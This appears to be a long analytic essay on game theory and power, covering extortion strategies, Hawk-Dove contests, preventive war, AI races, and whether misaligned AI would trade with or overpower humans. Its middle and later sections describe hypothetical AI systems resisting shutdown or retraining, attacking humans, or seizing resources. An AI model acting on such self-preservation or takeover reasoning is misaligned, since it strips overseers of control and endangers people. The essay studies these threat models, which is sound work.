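She must not be too generous. Suppose she falls short of the full reward by 1. For her strategy to be secure against any newcomer, her partner must fall short by at least

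(N + 1)/(2N − 1),

where N is the size of the population. This is about 0.51 in a population of 100, 0.58 in a population of ten and 0.8 in a population of three. Small groups leave less room for generosity because a player can get ahead of the rest by hurting a rival more than she hurts herself. In the smallest populations, defectors tended to dominate.

The formula assumes that success only slightly affects whom people copy, although the simulations gave similar results when the effect was stronger. Stewart and Plotkin allow new strategies to appear at random, but their players never make a wrong move by accident. Press and Dyson also leave out such accidents, and they consider only a single pair of players rather than a population. Neither model therefore tests whether its strategies would survive the mistakes that ruin tit-for-tat.

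It also matters that everyone belongs to one population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, likewise found that extortion fails in a single population of more than about ten. They then considered two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, or rulers and subjects, where extortioners in the same population never face each other. If the microbes adapt faster than their hosts, they quickly come to cooperate with extortionate hosts, and the hosts end up with more than 90 per cent of the gains. The side that adapts more slowly gains the advantage, even if it is not the stronger one. This gives reason to doubt that evolution will produce fair terms between unequal groups.

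### Hawks, Doves and possession

Sometimes two agents want a thing that only one can hold, such as a nesting site or a well. Biologists model this with the *Hawk-Dove game*. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove retreats from a Hawk. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury subtracts 10. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves get 2 each on average. When two equally matched Hawks fight, one gains 4 and the other loses 10, so each averages −3.

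A lone Hawk among Doves would get 4 every time, so Hawks would spread. Doves would spread in a population of Hawks, because a Dove's 0 is better than −3. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* notes that the two do equally well when the share of Hawks equals the prize divided by the injury. Here that share is 40 per cent, so on average a Dove gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a Hawk gets 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

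This assumes that agents copy the strategy that earns the most overall. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* shows that if they instead copy anyone who does better than them in a single encounter, only a population of Hawks is stable. They would all be worse off, because they would be copying strategies that beat an opponent even when those strategies earn less overall.

Now suppose everyone follows the rule "the holder keeps it", fighting when in possession and retreating otherwise. Possession then decides who gets the prize, regardless of who is stronger, and nobody gets hurt. If each agent is the holder half the time, it gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. An agent that always fought would average only 0.5, and one that never fought would average 1, so the rule is stable.

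The opposite rule, that the newcomer takes the prize and the holder leaves, is equally stable in the model. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* reports that this rule is almost non-existent in nature, and that explaining its rarity requires some further difference between owners and intruders, such as how much each values the property. One likely reason is that few things are worth having if the next passer-by can take them. For example, a bird that had to give up its nest to every visitor would never raise any chicks.

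### When strength overrides possession

As a defender of the argument for power may point out, the rule works only because the holder could injure the intruder, so it does not protect owners who cannot hurt anyone. But the holder need not be the stronger of the two. An intruder with probability p of winning a fight can expect 4p − 10(1 − p) from attacking a holder who fights back, which is positive only when p is more than 5/7, about 71 per cent. An intruder with a 65 per cent chance of winning therefore does better to leave the holder alone, even though the holder is weaker. One with an 80 per cent chance will attack, and a holder who knows this should retreat.

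The threshold depends on how harmful injuries are. If the loss from an injury were only 1, an intruder would attack with any chance of winning above 20 per cent, and possession would protect very few holders. Conventions of this kind, like the settlements in Fearon's model, can depart further from the balance of power when fighting is more destructive.

Evidence from animals is mixed. The best-known experiment used speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, the experimenter netted a male that held a patch, waited for another to move in, and let the first one go. The new holder always won, which suggested that ownership alone settled the contest. But later observers found that a male who had left his patch for a while usually won it back. *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004)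 suggests that more aggressive males come to hold the patches over time, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. It concludes that truly arbitrary rules for settling contests "may be rare or non-existent in the wild". *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* still lists butterflies, damselflies and social spiders among the animals that retreat from a resident regardless of its fighting ability.

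Fiddler crabs fit the ownership rule better. In *What factors contribute to an ownership advantage?*, Fayed, Jennions and Backwell found that owners won 92 per cent of natural fights in one species, and that fighting ability had almost nothing to do with it (a correlation of 0.02). Knowing how much food the territory held had a small effect (0.18), and established relations with the neighbours had a larger one (0.29). Both give an owner reason to value its territory more than a stranger does, which is more like the resolve of people defending their own country than an arbitrary rule about who came first.

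These explanations are hard to tell apart. Kokko, Lopez-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) reviewed the evidence on whether respect for owners depends on differences in fighting ability and found it inconclusive, because experiments often cannot separate how much an animal wants to fight from whether it wins.

Defending property can also benefit owners when it rarely stops a theft. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models owners who differ in how willing they are to fight, and thieves who can learn which owners to avoid. Cautious thieves then do better, which makes aggression more worthwhile for owners. A shopkeeper who chases every thief may never recover any stolen goods, but thieves will start going to other shops.

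### Does forgiveness win in the long run?

Strategies that forgive a little and punish a little often do well in large groups whose members learn from each other, but they do not always prevail. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that evolution could settle on either cooperation or defection, depending on factors such as the mutation rate and how quickly new players replaced old ones. This evidence does not fully support the hope, often expressed in online debates about AI, that forgiving reciprocity wins in the long run and that even very capable agents will therefore end up cooperating.

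The hope also depends on several conditions:

- The parties must expect to meet again, with no known last meeting. Tit-for-tat needs more patience than permanent retaliation does. Someone who defects once against it and then makes amends gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so the discount factor has to be at least 2/3 to make this unprofitable.
- They must be able to identify each other. An agent that can come back under a new name need not fear retaliation. Recognition can also help exploiters, who may spare their own kind and prey on everyone else. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortion-like strategies can be stable if they come with this ability. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that the strategies best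 at resisting invaders used "handshakes", opening moves that identify one of their own.
- They must be able to punish, which Borah's AI peasants could not do.
- None of them can be in a position to eliminate another, since a victim that no longer exists cannot retaliate.

Other agents can sometimes retaliate on a victim's behalf. But the prospect of neutral cities joining the war could have saved Melos only if the Athenians had expected to be weak enough one day for those cities to make a difference.

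## Coexistence with a much stronger or fast-growing party

In a repeated game, a patient agent holds back because its victim can punish it later. If the agent can win once and for all, it no longer faces that threat, and the patience that favoured peace may now favour war. This makes permanent victory the hardest case for anyone who denies that power decides outcomes in the long run.

### A victory that lasts

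Suppose peace pays a strong agent 3 in every period for ever. If it attacks, it wins with probability q and then gets 5 in every period for ever. If it loses, it gets nothing from then on. With a discount factor of d, peace is worth 3/(1 − d) and an attack is worth 5q/(1 − d). Attacking therefore pays when

5q > 3, or q > 0.6.

The discount factor no longer affects the choice. Unlike the raiding village in the prisoner's dilemma, the winner here has only good rounds ahead, so a ruler makes the same choice whether planning one year ahead or centuries ahead.

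If attacking also involves an initial loss, a more patient agent has more reason to attack. Suppose the agent has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so that it gains 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 per period on average, but must first give up 8 to fight the war. With a discount factor of 0.8, its gains add up to only 5, so it leaves its neighbour alone. A more patient agent with a factor of 0.95 attacks, because its gains add up to 20.

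The weaker side can try to lower q, the strong agent's chance of winning, by arming or finding allies. It can also try to make peace more valuable to the strong agent. If trade brings the strong agent 4.5 per period instead of 3, it needs a 90 per cent chance of winning before it attacks. If trade brings it more than 5, attacking leaves it worse off even if it is certain to win. A party that cannot defend itself can therefore still be safe, as long as the strong agent gains more from trading with it than from seizing its possessions.

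However, a peaceful record is poor evidence that such a party is safe. In this example, an agent with even odds of winning will keep the peace. But if it expects its odds to reach 90 per cent in ten years, it has good reason to wait until then and attack, and its neighbour may anticipate the attack.

### Promises from a rising party

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a declining party and a rising one may be unable to make a treaty to avoid war. The declining side would accept a share that reflects its present strength, and the rising side would gladly promise it. But the rising side will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can hold it to that promise.

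Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a year. War would permanently destroy a tenth of this income, and the winner would take the rest. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.3 from next year on.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year to the declining state. A treaty that gave it 0.65 every year would be better for both states, since the rising state would keep 0.35 and can expect only 0.27 from a war now. But from next year the rising state can expect 0.63 from a war, so it will not accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.37 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the declining state expects a total of 12.6 from fighting now and no more than about 8 from peace, even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income, so it attacks.

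In general, if both sides are very patient, peace breaks down when

s(1 − w) > w,

where s is the shift in the probability of winning and w is the fraction of income that war destroys. Put in words, the shift in power has to be larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. When war destroys a tenth of the income, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. When it destroys three tenths, the shift has to be about 43 points, and the two states in the example could have stayed at peace.

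Patience also makes peace harder to sustain here. A less patient declining state, with a discount factor of 0.5, would get 1.26 from war and up to 1.37 from peace, because one very good year would be enough to compensate it for not fighting.

A slower shift is easier to survive, but how slow it has to be depends on how much the parties value the future. If the same change in the odds is spread evenly over twenty years and the discount factor is 0.95, the rising state can make yearly concessions that leave both sides better off than war. With a discount factor of 0.99 it cannot, because the declining state expects 63 from attacking at once and only about 48 from peace, even if its rival hands over everything for all twenty years. Krainin (2015) connects preventive war with long-term shifts like this one.

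Powell finds the same problem in situations where neither side is growing, such as when striking first gives an advantage. If whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of the prize, each side can expect 54 per cent of the prize from attacking first, and no division gives both that much. Both would still prefer an equal split to a war, but each would have to trust the other not to attack while they negotiated.

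Another is bargaining over something that is itself a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. A state might be willing to give up the pass if its neighbour would then demand nothing more. But the neighbour will be stronger once it holds the pass, and can use that strength to demand more. The territory Czechoslovakia gave up to Germany in 1938 was a concession of this kind. Britain was unsure for much of the 1930s what would satisfy Hitler. After he took the rest of Czechoslovakia, it grew more confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote "I don't see any way of accommodating him". In this case, learning more about the opponent made war more likely.

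Even a stable balance can be too expensive to keep up. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about what it would cost to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, and wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell shows that this reasoning is not crazy on its own terms. If two patient states spend a fifth of their joint income on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only a tenth of it, at least one of them would rather fight. (Eisenhower did not start the war, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed without one.)

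These examples partly support the argument for power. Agents who consider future strength may fight over it, and a treaty that ignores a coming shift in power may not last. But the state that attacks to prevent its decline loses three times in ten, and the same shift leads to war in some examples and peace in others, depending on how patient the parties are and how much a war would destroy.

### States racing to build advanced AI

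The commitment problem is especially serious for governments competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The first state to have it might invent new weapons, outgrow every other economy or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise beforehand to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, but if it became too strong for any coalition to punish, only its goodwill would make it keep that promise. A rival that would accept another country having superintelligence under a binding agreement might still attack because no such agreement was possible.

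Nuclear weapons complicate this calculation. Suppose two states have even odds in a war that would destroy 60 per cent of everything, and a later war would be just as destructive whatever either of them builds. Then no shift in the odds is large enough to justify a preventive war, because even a state that was certain to win would get only 0.4, and its rival could still bargain for 0.6. The danger is that the new technology could make a later war do little damage to whoever has it. If the declining state expects to be helpless from next year on, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year to it. That is better than one last year with the entire income if its discount factor is above 0.8.

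That conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions, that helplessness is as bad as getting nothing and that an attack would stop the rival's project. A government might expect tolerable treatment from a victorious democracy, for example, or might bomb several data centres and miss the one the project depended on.

Secrecy also affects whether a shift in power leads to war. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a shift should not cause war if it comes from military investments that everyone can see and that take time to take effect. The rival would threaten to attack before the investment was complete, and the investor, knowing this, would not begin. On this argument, war requires some uncertainty about whether a shift is coming. For instance, Iran says its nuclear programme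 is peaceful, but rivals can't be sure, because Iran would say the same if the programme were military.

AI is a bad case by this standard. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what is running inside it. Inspectors might help, but a government that learns exactly how far behind it is may become more frightened.

### When the other party is an AI system

AI systems may also come into conflict with people directly. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with ours. He finds that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large.

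The first problem is poor information. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody can reliably read an AI system's reasoning from its inner workings, and there has never been a war between people and AI systems from which to estimate the odds. People and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

The second difficulty is that power can shift. An AI system may gain new abilities suddenly as it gets more data and computing power, or may improve itself, whereas a state's army rarely doubles in strength overnight. A bargain that suits both sides may therefore be out of date within months.

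Goldstein adds a third, less discussed obstacle. Enemies often limit a war by settling on *focal points*, rules that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to see them. Two states may spare each other's cities, for example, because both have cities. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, so we would have no obvious restraint to offer it in return for sparing ours.

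Based on this diagnosis, he suggests measuring AI systems better, capping increases in their capabilities, and designing them to analyse information the way people do. He also considers giving them territory or a place in democratic government. Giving territory to a possible enemy could make peace more likely, odd as that sounds, because the enemy would then have something to lose. A cap on capabilities would address the commitment problem most directly, but it would have to bind companies and governments that have their own reasons to race.

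The model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger. Goldstein points out that nobody uses it to explain what happens when people step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

### Legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the incentives through law. They divide AI systems into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system has roughly human abilities, within a wide margin, so it might win or lose a conflict with people. Their proposal covers moderate-power systems, which they expect to dominate the short and medium term.

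Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. If its goals match the owner's only partly, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it in favour of one that matches better. The system would then fail at its goal, so it has a reason to resist, and governments would probably come to the owner's aid. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack by either side as an attempt to disable the other permanently. They illustrate the incentives with these payoffs, here with the humans' first:

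| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

A promise not to shut AI systems down is not enough either. Suppose people exploit an AI system but treat it a little better, so that people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI then prefers to obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. It would also be dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AI, because its best response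 to being left in peace would be to attack them.

Salib and Goldstein propose enforceable contracts for ordinary business between the two sides, rather than a contract not to attack each other, which no court would be left to enforce after a successful attack. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise its customers could threaten it instead of offering something in return. Corporations already have rights of this kind, even though nobody assumes their goals match the public's.

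In one example, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, the most it could have got by attacking. Each exchange creates new value, while an attacker gains only once and loses its trading partner. Once AI systems own property and have business to lose, the law can also deter them with fines and other penalties.

The proposal would probably make peace easier, but the argument for it has three weak points. The first is that Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would in general only mean more exchanges, which is true only if the traders are extremely patient. If each side discounts the next exchange by a factor of 0.999, all future trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts, and attacking is better. The factor has to be above 0.9994. This means a yearly factor of about 0.8 for parties that trade every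 day, which is not demanding, but about 0.993 for parties that trade once a month.

The comparison also gives the attacker a fixed sum, while the trader's gains keep growing. A victor that seized factories and power stations could run them indefinitely. If they brought in more each year than peaceful trade does, this would become the case with payoffs of 5 and 3, where no amount of patience favours peace.

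The third weak point is that mutual attack is still an equilibrium after the reform, because an agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Rights still improve the situation, since attacking is no longer always best, but only best for an agent that distrusts the other side. Larger gains from trade reduce the trust required. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an agent needs to think the other is more likely than not to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of just over one in six is enough. But Goldstein's other paper gives good reasons to expect distrust.

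Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for a long time have less religious violence today, and in one experiment Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern people of similar abilities, and neither group in the Indian cities was about to become far more productive than the other.

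### Comparative advantage and its limit

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to sell. The theory of *comparative advantage* shows that they could still have something to offer an AI that was better than them at every job, because whether both parties gain from trade depends on how much of one good each gives up to make another.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, while a human can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B. The AI is better at making both. But for each unit of B it makes, it gives up 2 units of A, whereas the human gives up only half a unit. If the human spends an hour making 2 units of B and trades them to the AI for 2 units of A, she has twice as much A as she could have made herself. The AI would have had to give up 4 units of A to make those 2 units of B. It gives her only 2, so it ends up with 2 more units of A than if it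 had made the B itself.

This does not stop working as the AI improves. If it becomes ten times faster at making both goods, it still gives up 2 units of A for each unit of B, and it still gains 2 from an hour of the human's work. (If it improved only at making B, it might reach the point where B was as cheap for it as for the human, and there would be no reason to trade.)

But comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking what the other party has. Suppose the AI could raise its own output by 1 per cent by seizing the food, land and energy the human needs. When it makes 100 units of A an hour, seizing them would bring it 1 more unit and trade brings it 2, so trading is better. When it makes 1,000 units an hour, seizing them would bring it 10 and trade still brings it 2. Seizing becomes the better choice once the AI makes more than 200 units an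 hour. The lowest price worth her accepting is just over 1 unit of A, since she could make 1 unit on her own, and offering that price would keep her safe only until the AI made about 300 units an hour.

Seizure would also cause the AI some losses, which may protect her for longer. But most of those losses would happen only once, while the AI would keep gaining the extra 8 units every hour.

Trade theory does not guarantee that a worker's best available wage will cover what she needs to survive. Horses faced a similar problem. They could pull carts as well in 1960 as in 1910, but tractors and trucks had made the land that grew their feed more valuable for other uses, and the number of horses in the United States fell by more than 80%.

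Salib and Goldstein think human labour would stay valuable if the AI's scarcest resource were something people do not use, such as specialised computer chips. An AI short of chips could pay people in energy to do work that would otherwise take up chip time. But they accept that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI's incentive would be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

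Their distinction is useful over a few years or decades. It holds less well over longer periods, because an AI with enough energy, land and raw materials can build more chips. The farther ahead the AI plans, the more likely it is to see people's resources as a means of making more chips.

### Whether law would bind the strong

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, is more optimistic. In online debates he has argued that AI systems with goals of their own would probably work, trade and obey the law, even if they became much more capable than people. He argues that war is wasteful and that an agent can usually get resources more efficiently by earning them. He also doubts that AI systems would form a single side. Many systems with different goals would need courts and property rights to deal with one another, and an attack on one class of owners might make the others fear they would be next.

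Retired people show that a weaker group can coexist with a much stronger one. They own a great deal, and younger people could easily take it by force, but hardly anyone proposes this. The same laws protect everyone's savings, and a society that robbed one group of owners would have trouble persuading the rest to invest.

Critics reply that retired people are a misleading example. The young have parents and expect to grow old, while an AI system will never become human. People have also built legal systems that protected some owners and excluded others. Slaveholders enforced contracts among themselves for centuries, and European settlers respected each other's titles to land they had taken from its inhabitants. A rule that protected AI systems and excluded people might be just as stable, since every AI system would know that the rule protected it.

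The coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin supports the critics here. In it, Ann, Bob and Carl were safe together with powers of 3, 4 and 5. If Eve joins them with a power of 0.1, the other three have nearly all the power and know they can live together without her, so they throw her out. The strong spare a weak member when removing her would upset the balance among the rest, but if she is weak enough, nobody's safety depends on her. To stay, she would need to contribute something the others wanted to keep, and the model leaves out such contributions.

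The two sides also differ on what a negotiated settlement with a misaligned AI would be worth. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.99, and each side would lose 0.5 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, whoever won. By Fearon's reasoning, a settlement could then give people between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the stakes. An optimist can point out that if the economy grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times everything the world produces today. A pessimist can answer that people would have to keep this share while the AI continued to grow. If the AI became certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, people would be like the weaker agents in the jungle, and a treaty signed earlier would not protect them.

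Barnett's argument is stronger if there are many AI systems, none of which could defeat the others, and all of them rely on courts that people also use. Seizing human property could then weaken courts the AI systems need, so they would have reason not to do it even if humans were weak. His critics' argument is stronger if one system becomes far more powerful than the rest, or if many copies of one system share a goal and act together. Nobody knows which of these situations is more likely, so confidence on either side seems premature.

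### What could protect the weaker side

Shared institutions protect the weak best when the strong cannot keep the part they need and discard the rest. If people and AI systems hold shares in the same companies, and the same registers record who owns what, a purge of human owners would throw many other claims into doubt. Yet a purge may go ahead even if it damages the economy. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants of Jewish descent and used it to find more victims. Portugal's trade suffered as foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there, but the Inquisition carried on because it kept the money and other people bore most of the loss.

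The weaker side could also deliberately make seizure less rewarding. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI after a takeover, modeled on the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles if the leadership was dead. This would make war more damaging and so widen the range of possible settlements. It would work only if the AI could not disable it first, and an accident could be as bad as the attack it was meant to deter.

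Gradual change gives people time to adjust the terms and learn whether the other party keeps its promises. In the twenty-year example, however, it helped parties with a discount factor of 0.95 but not those with a factor of 0.99. An AI system that does not age may well be in the second group. A cap on capabilities, like the one Goldstein suggests, is safer than a slow rise if it holds.

A promise is also more credible if the other side can check it. States can sometimes let inspectors count missiles. The equivalent for an AI system would be a way to read its goals and confirm that they will survive its next upgrade. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably. If they could, an AI might be able to make more credible commitments than any human government, since nobody can inspect a president's intentions or guarantee those of his successors. Two states in an AI race might likewise build systems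 that refuse to help their owners subjugate other countries, and let each other verify that the systems would refuse.

The last protection for the weak is a strong agent that cares what happens to them. Hume's defenceless creatures were in this position, since they could rely on humane treatment but not on justice. If an AI counts every doubling of its resources as an equal gain, even a slight concern for people would be enough for it to leave them 1 per cent of everything, because it would give up only about a seventieth of a doubling. An AI that counts every unit of resources equally would need a much stronger concern, and a stronger one still each time it found a more productive use for their land. If both AIs were equally powerful and cared only slightly about people, people would live under the first and starve under the second.

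## Whether long competition leaves only power-seeking values

A strong agent that cares a little about weaker ones protects them only as long as it, or whatever replaces it, keeps caring. Premise 4 of the argument for power is a reason to doubt that the caring will last. Caring uses resources, the small losses add up, and eventually the only agents left may be those that spent resources only to gain more power.

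### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One increases its resources by 3 per cent each period, and the other by 2 per cent because it spends the difference on music. The second agent holds about 27 per cent of the total after 100 periods and about 0.006 per cent after 1,000.

A smaller difference takes longer to have the same effect. If the music lover cut its spending until it grew by 2.99 per cent, it would still hold almost 48 per cent after 1,000 periods, but only about 0.006 per cent after 100,000. A single expense is much less dangerous, because an agent that gives away a thousandth of its resources once, and then grows as fast as its rival, stays a thousandth behind.

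An agent with a tiny share of total wealth can still spend a lot on things it values, such as music. After 1,000 periods of growth at 2 per cent, it has about 400 million times what it started with. Its small share is a problem only if its rival can take this wealth away, or if both of them need something that doesn't grow, such as land.

The calculation also assumes unlimited room for growth, yet over 1,000 periods the faster agent's holdings would have to grow about 7 trillion-fold. If there is only room for the two agents' combined holdings to grow a thousandfold, they run out after about 254 periods, when the music lover still has nearly 8 per cent of the total. It can keep that share for ever if it can defend it.

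Constant growth rates are another doubtful assumption. A leader may slow down as it uses up the easiest opportunities, while a follower copies its best ideas. If the slower agent lags because it is less skilled, rather than because it spends more on music, it could also lend its resources to the faster one at 2.5 per cent interest per period. Both would gain, as long as the borrower could be made to repay the loan.

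### The case for selection

The best-known statement of the worry is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander names competition that nobody controls after Moloch, the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. Carlsmith summarises the argument in an essay about AI and control. Competition rewards power, and power is not the same as goodness, so a competitor that gives up some goodness for more power is more likely to win. Alexander fears that such competition will eventually eliminate art, science, love, philosophy and even consciousness.

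The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Guive Assadi's description of the argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, some colonists would use the resources of a new star system for their own enjoyment, and others would use everything to send out more colonists. The second group would reach more new systems, so agents whose main goal was to reproduce might come to hold most of the universe.

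Assadi also gives a historical example. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win when the two fought over land. Thousands of years later almost everybody farmed, although nobody had chosen this and early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than foragers. Assadi thinks this could happen again, and uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

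The modern world is full of practices that competition should perhaps have eliminated. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests two reasons why such practices may not last. First, people now live far above subsistence, which they cannot do indefinitely if populations keep growing and resources do not. Second, technology has changed too quickly for selection to find the most competitive institutions for any one stage of it, but selection may find them if progress slows.

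*Long Views Are Competitive*, a later blog post by Hanson, applies the point to planning. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can ignore food and work and spend the day making art, as long as he avoids immediate dangers. Someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. Hanson complains that people who claim to take a long view mostly debate what they want and assume that somebody will be able to control competition.

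He is right that a lasting disadvantage becomes more serious over time. But a person who has to earn a living for ten years doesn't usually come to love money for its own sake. Likewise, farmers took over the world without wanting farmland more than anything else. They still cared about their children, their gods and their neighbours' opinions. Farming probably changed some of their values, such as their views on property, but its spread is better evidence that competition changes how people live than that it leaves them wanting only power.

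Another argument for selection, made in online debates about AI, starts from the difficulty of passing on values. An AI system that aims to grow quickly will build copies and improved versions of itself, and checking that each new version keeps its values takes time. A system that cares little about its successors' values can skip these checks.

Suppose a careful agent grows by 2 per cent a period and all its successors share its values. A careless one grows by 3 per cent, but in each period 2 per cent of its resources pass to successors with different values. The resources still serving its original values grow by only 0.9 per cent a period (1.03 × 0.98 ≈ 1.009), more slowly than the careful agent's. But if its successors are all equally careless, the careless agent and its successors together grow by 3 per cent a period and eventually hold nearly all the resources.

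In this example, selection favours AIs that are relaxed about the future, rather than AIs that love power. An AI that wants only paperclips would have to check its successors as carefully as one that wants only human happiness, so it would also fall behind. The result would be a changing mixture of values that nobody planned.

### Copying the winner

The music lover in the first example could have avoided its decline by growing 3 per cent a period for 1,000 periods, like its rival. It could then have spent half of everything there was on concerts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) puts the idea more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Whatever an AI with unwanted goals could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. He means influence that is useful for many purposes, as money is.

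The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then use that method herself, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

By the same reasoning, a group with 99 per cent of all resources could split into 99 parts, each as large as the rival that holds the remaining 1 per cent. If every part did what the rival does, the group would on average keep its 99 per cent.

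If strategy stealing works, competition selects for good strategy and patience, not for particular final goals. An agent that loves music and one that loves power would behave the same way while competing, and the losers would be agents that planned badly or could not wait. This undermines the claim that long competition leaves only power-seeking values, but it gives some support to the idea that power decides outcomes, because each agent's final share would depend largely on its starting share.

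The music lover also has to know when to stop copying. If it starts giving concerts too early, it falls behind again. If the competition never ends, it never gives a concert, and it has the same effect on the world as an agent that wanted only power.

Christiano presents strategy stealing as an assumption made for the sake of argument, not as an established fact. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that people may be unable to copy an AI's strategy because they do not understand it. They may also care less than the AI does about the distant future, which Christiano thinks would put them at a disadvantage only once. If people and an AI have equal resources, but people invest only a tenth of theirs for the long term and the AI invests everything, people start with about 9 per cent of the invested resources. They keep that share if their investments grow as fast as the AI's. Wei Dai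 replies that people could still lose much of the future's potential value through a single setback.

Christiano also worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems a good idea at the time. Strategy stealing does not help people who have given away the resources they would need to use it.

### Agents that want only to expand

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish well enough. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off. Two civilisations might race to settle the universe and burn much of it as fuel, although both would rather go slowly and have more left at the end. An arms race is a more familiar example. All the parties would welcome an agreement, so the difficulty is making one that holds. Carlsmith is optimistic that they could often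 do so.

In the second, some other set of values has an advantage that good agents cannot copy. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. An AI that makes paperclips would not want to do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. It cannot offer the locust a deal either, because the locust enjoys burning galaxies.

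How much such an advantage matters depends on how far apart the locust and its rival start and how fast they travel. If they start from nearly the same place, the locust reaches almost every distant galaxy first. If they start far apart, each has a head start on its own side. A locust that travels 1 per cent faster then reaches galaxies on its rival's side first only if they are more than a hundred times as far away as the two starting points are from each other. Because nothing can travel faster than light, a locust can be at most about 0.1 per cent faster than a rival that already moves at 99.9 per cent of that speed.

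The locust also uses up a lot of resources to expand quickly. Any patient agent would burn one galaxy to gain two, so the locust differs from a patient agent only when it burns more than it gains. It may end up with an enormous territory but few resources, which would leave it weak if it had to fight a rival that had saved its own.

Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both. The most effective strategy may involve tyranny or great suffering, which some agents mind more than others. Good agents may have frail humans to protect. Agents that do not stop to think may also get ahead, even if they later regret what they did. The success of liberal democracies reassures him only mildly, because a hundred years of evidence covers very few of the possible political systems.

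He concedes that he is choosing the most awkward competitor he can imagine, and that such a competitor may never arise. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. If A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, a long competition may keep cycling among them and never leave one kind of agent in charge.

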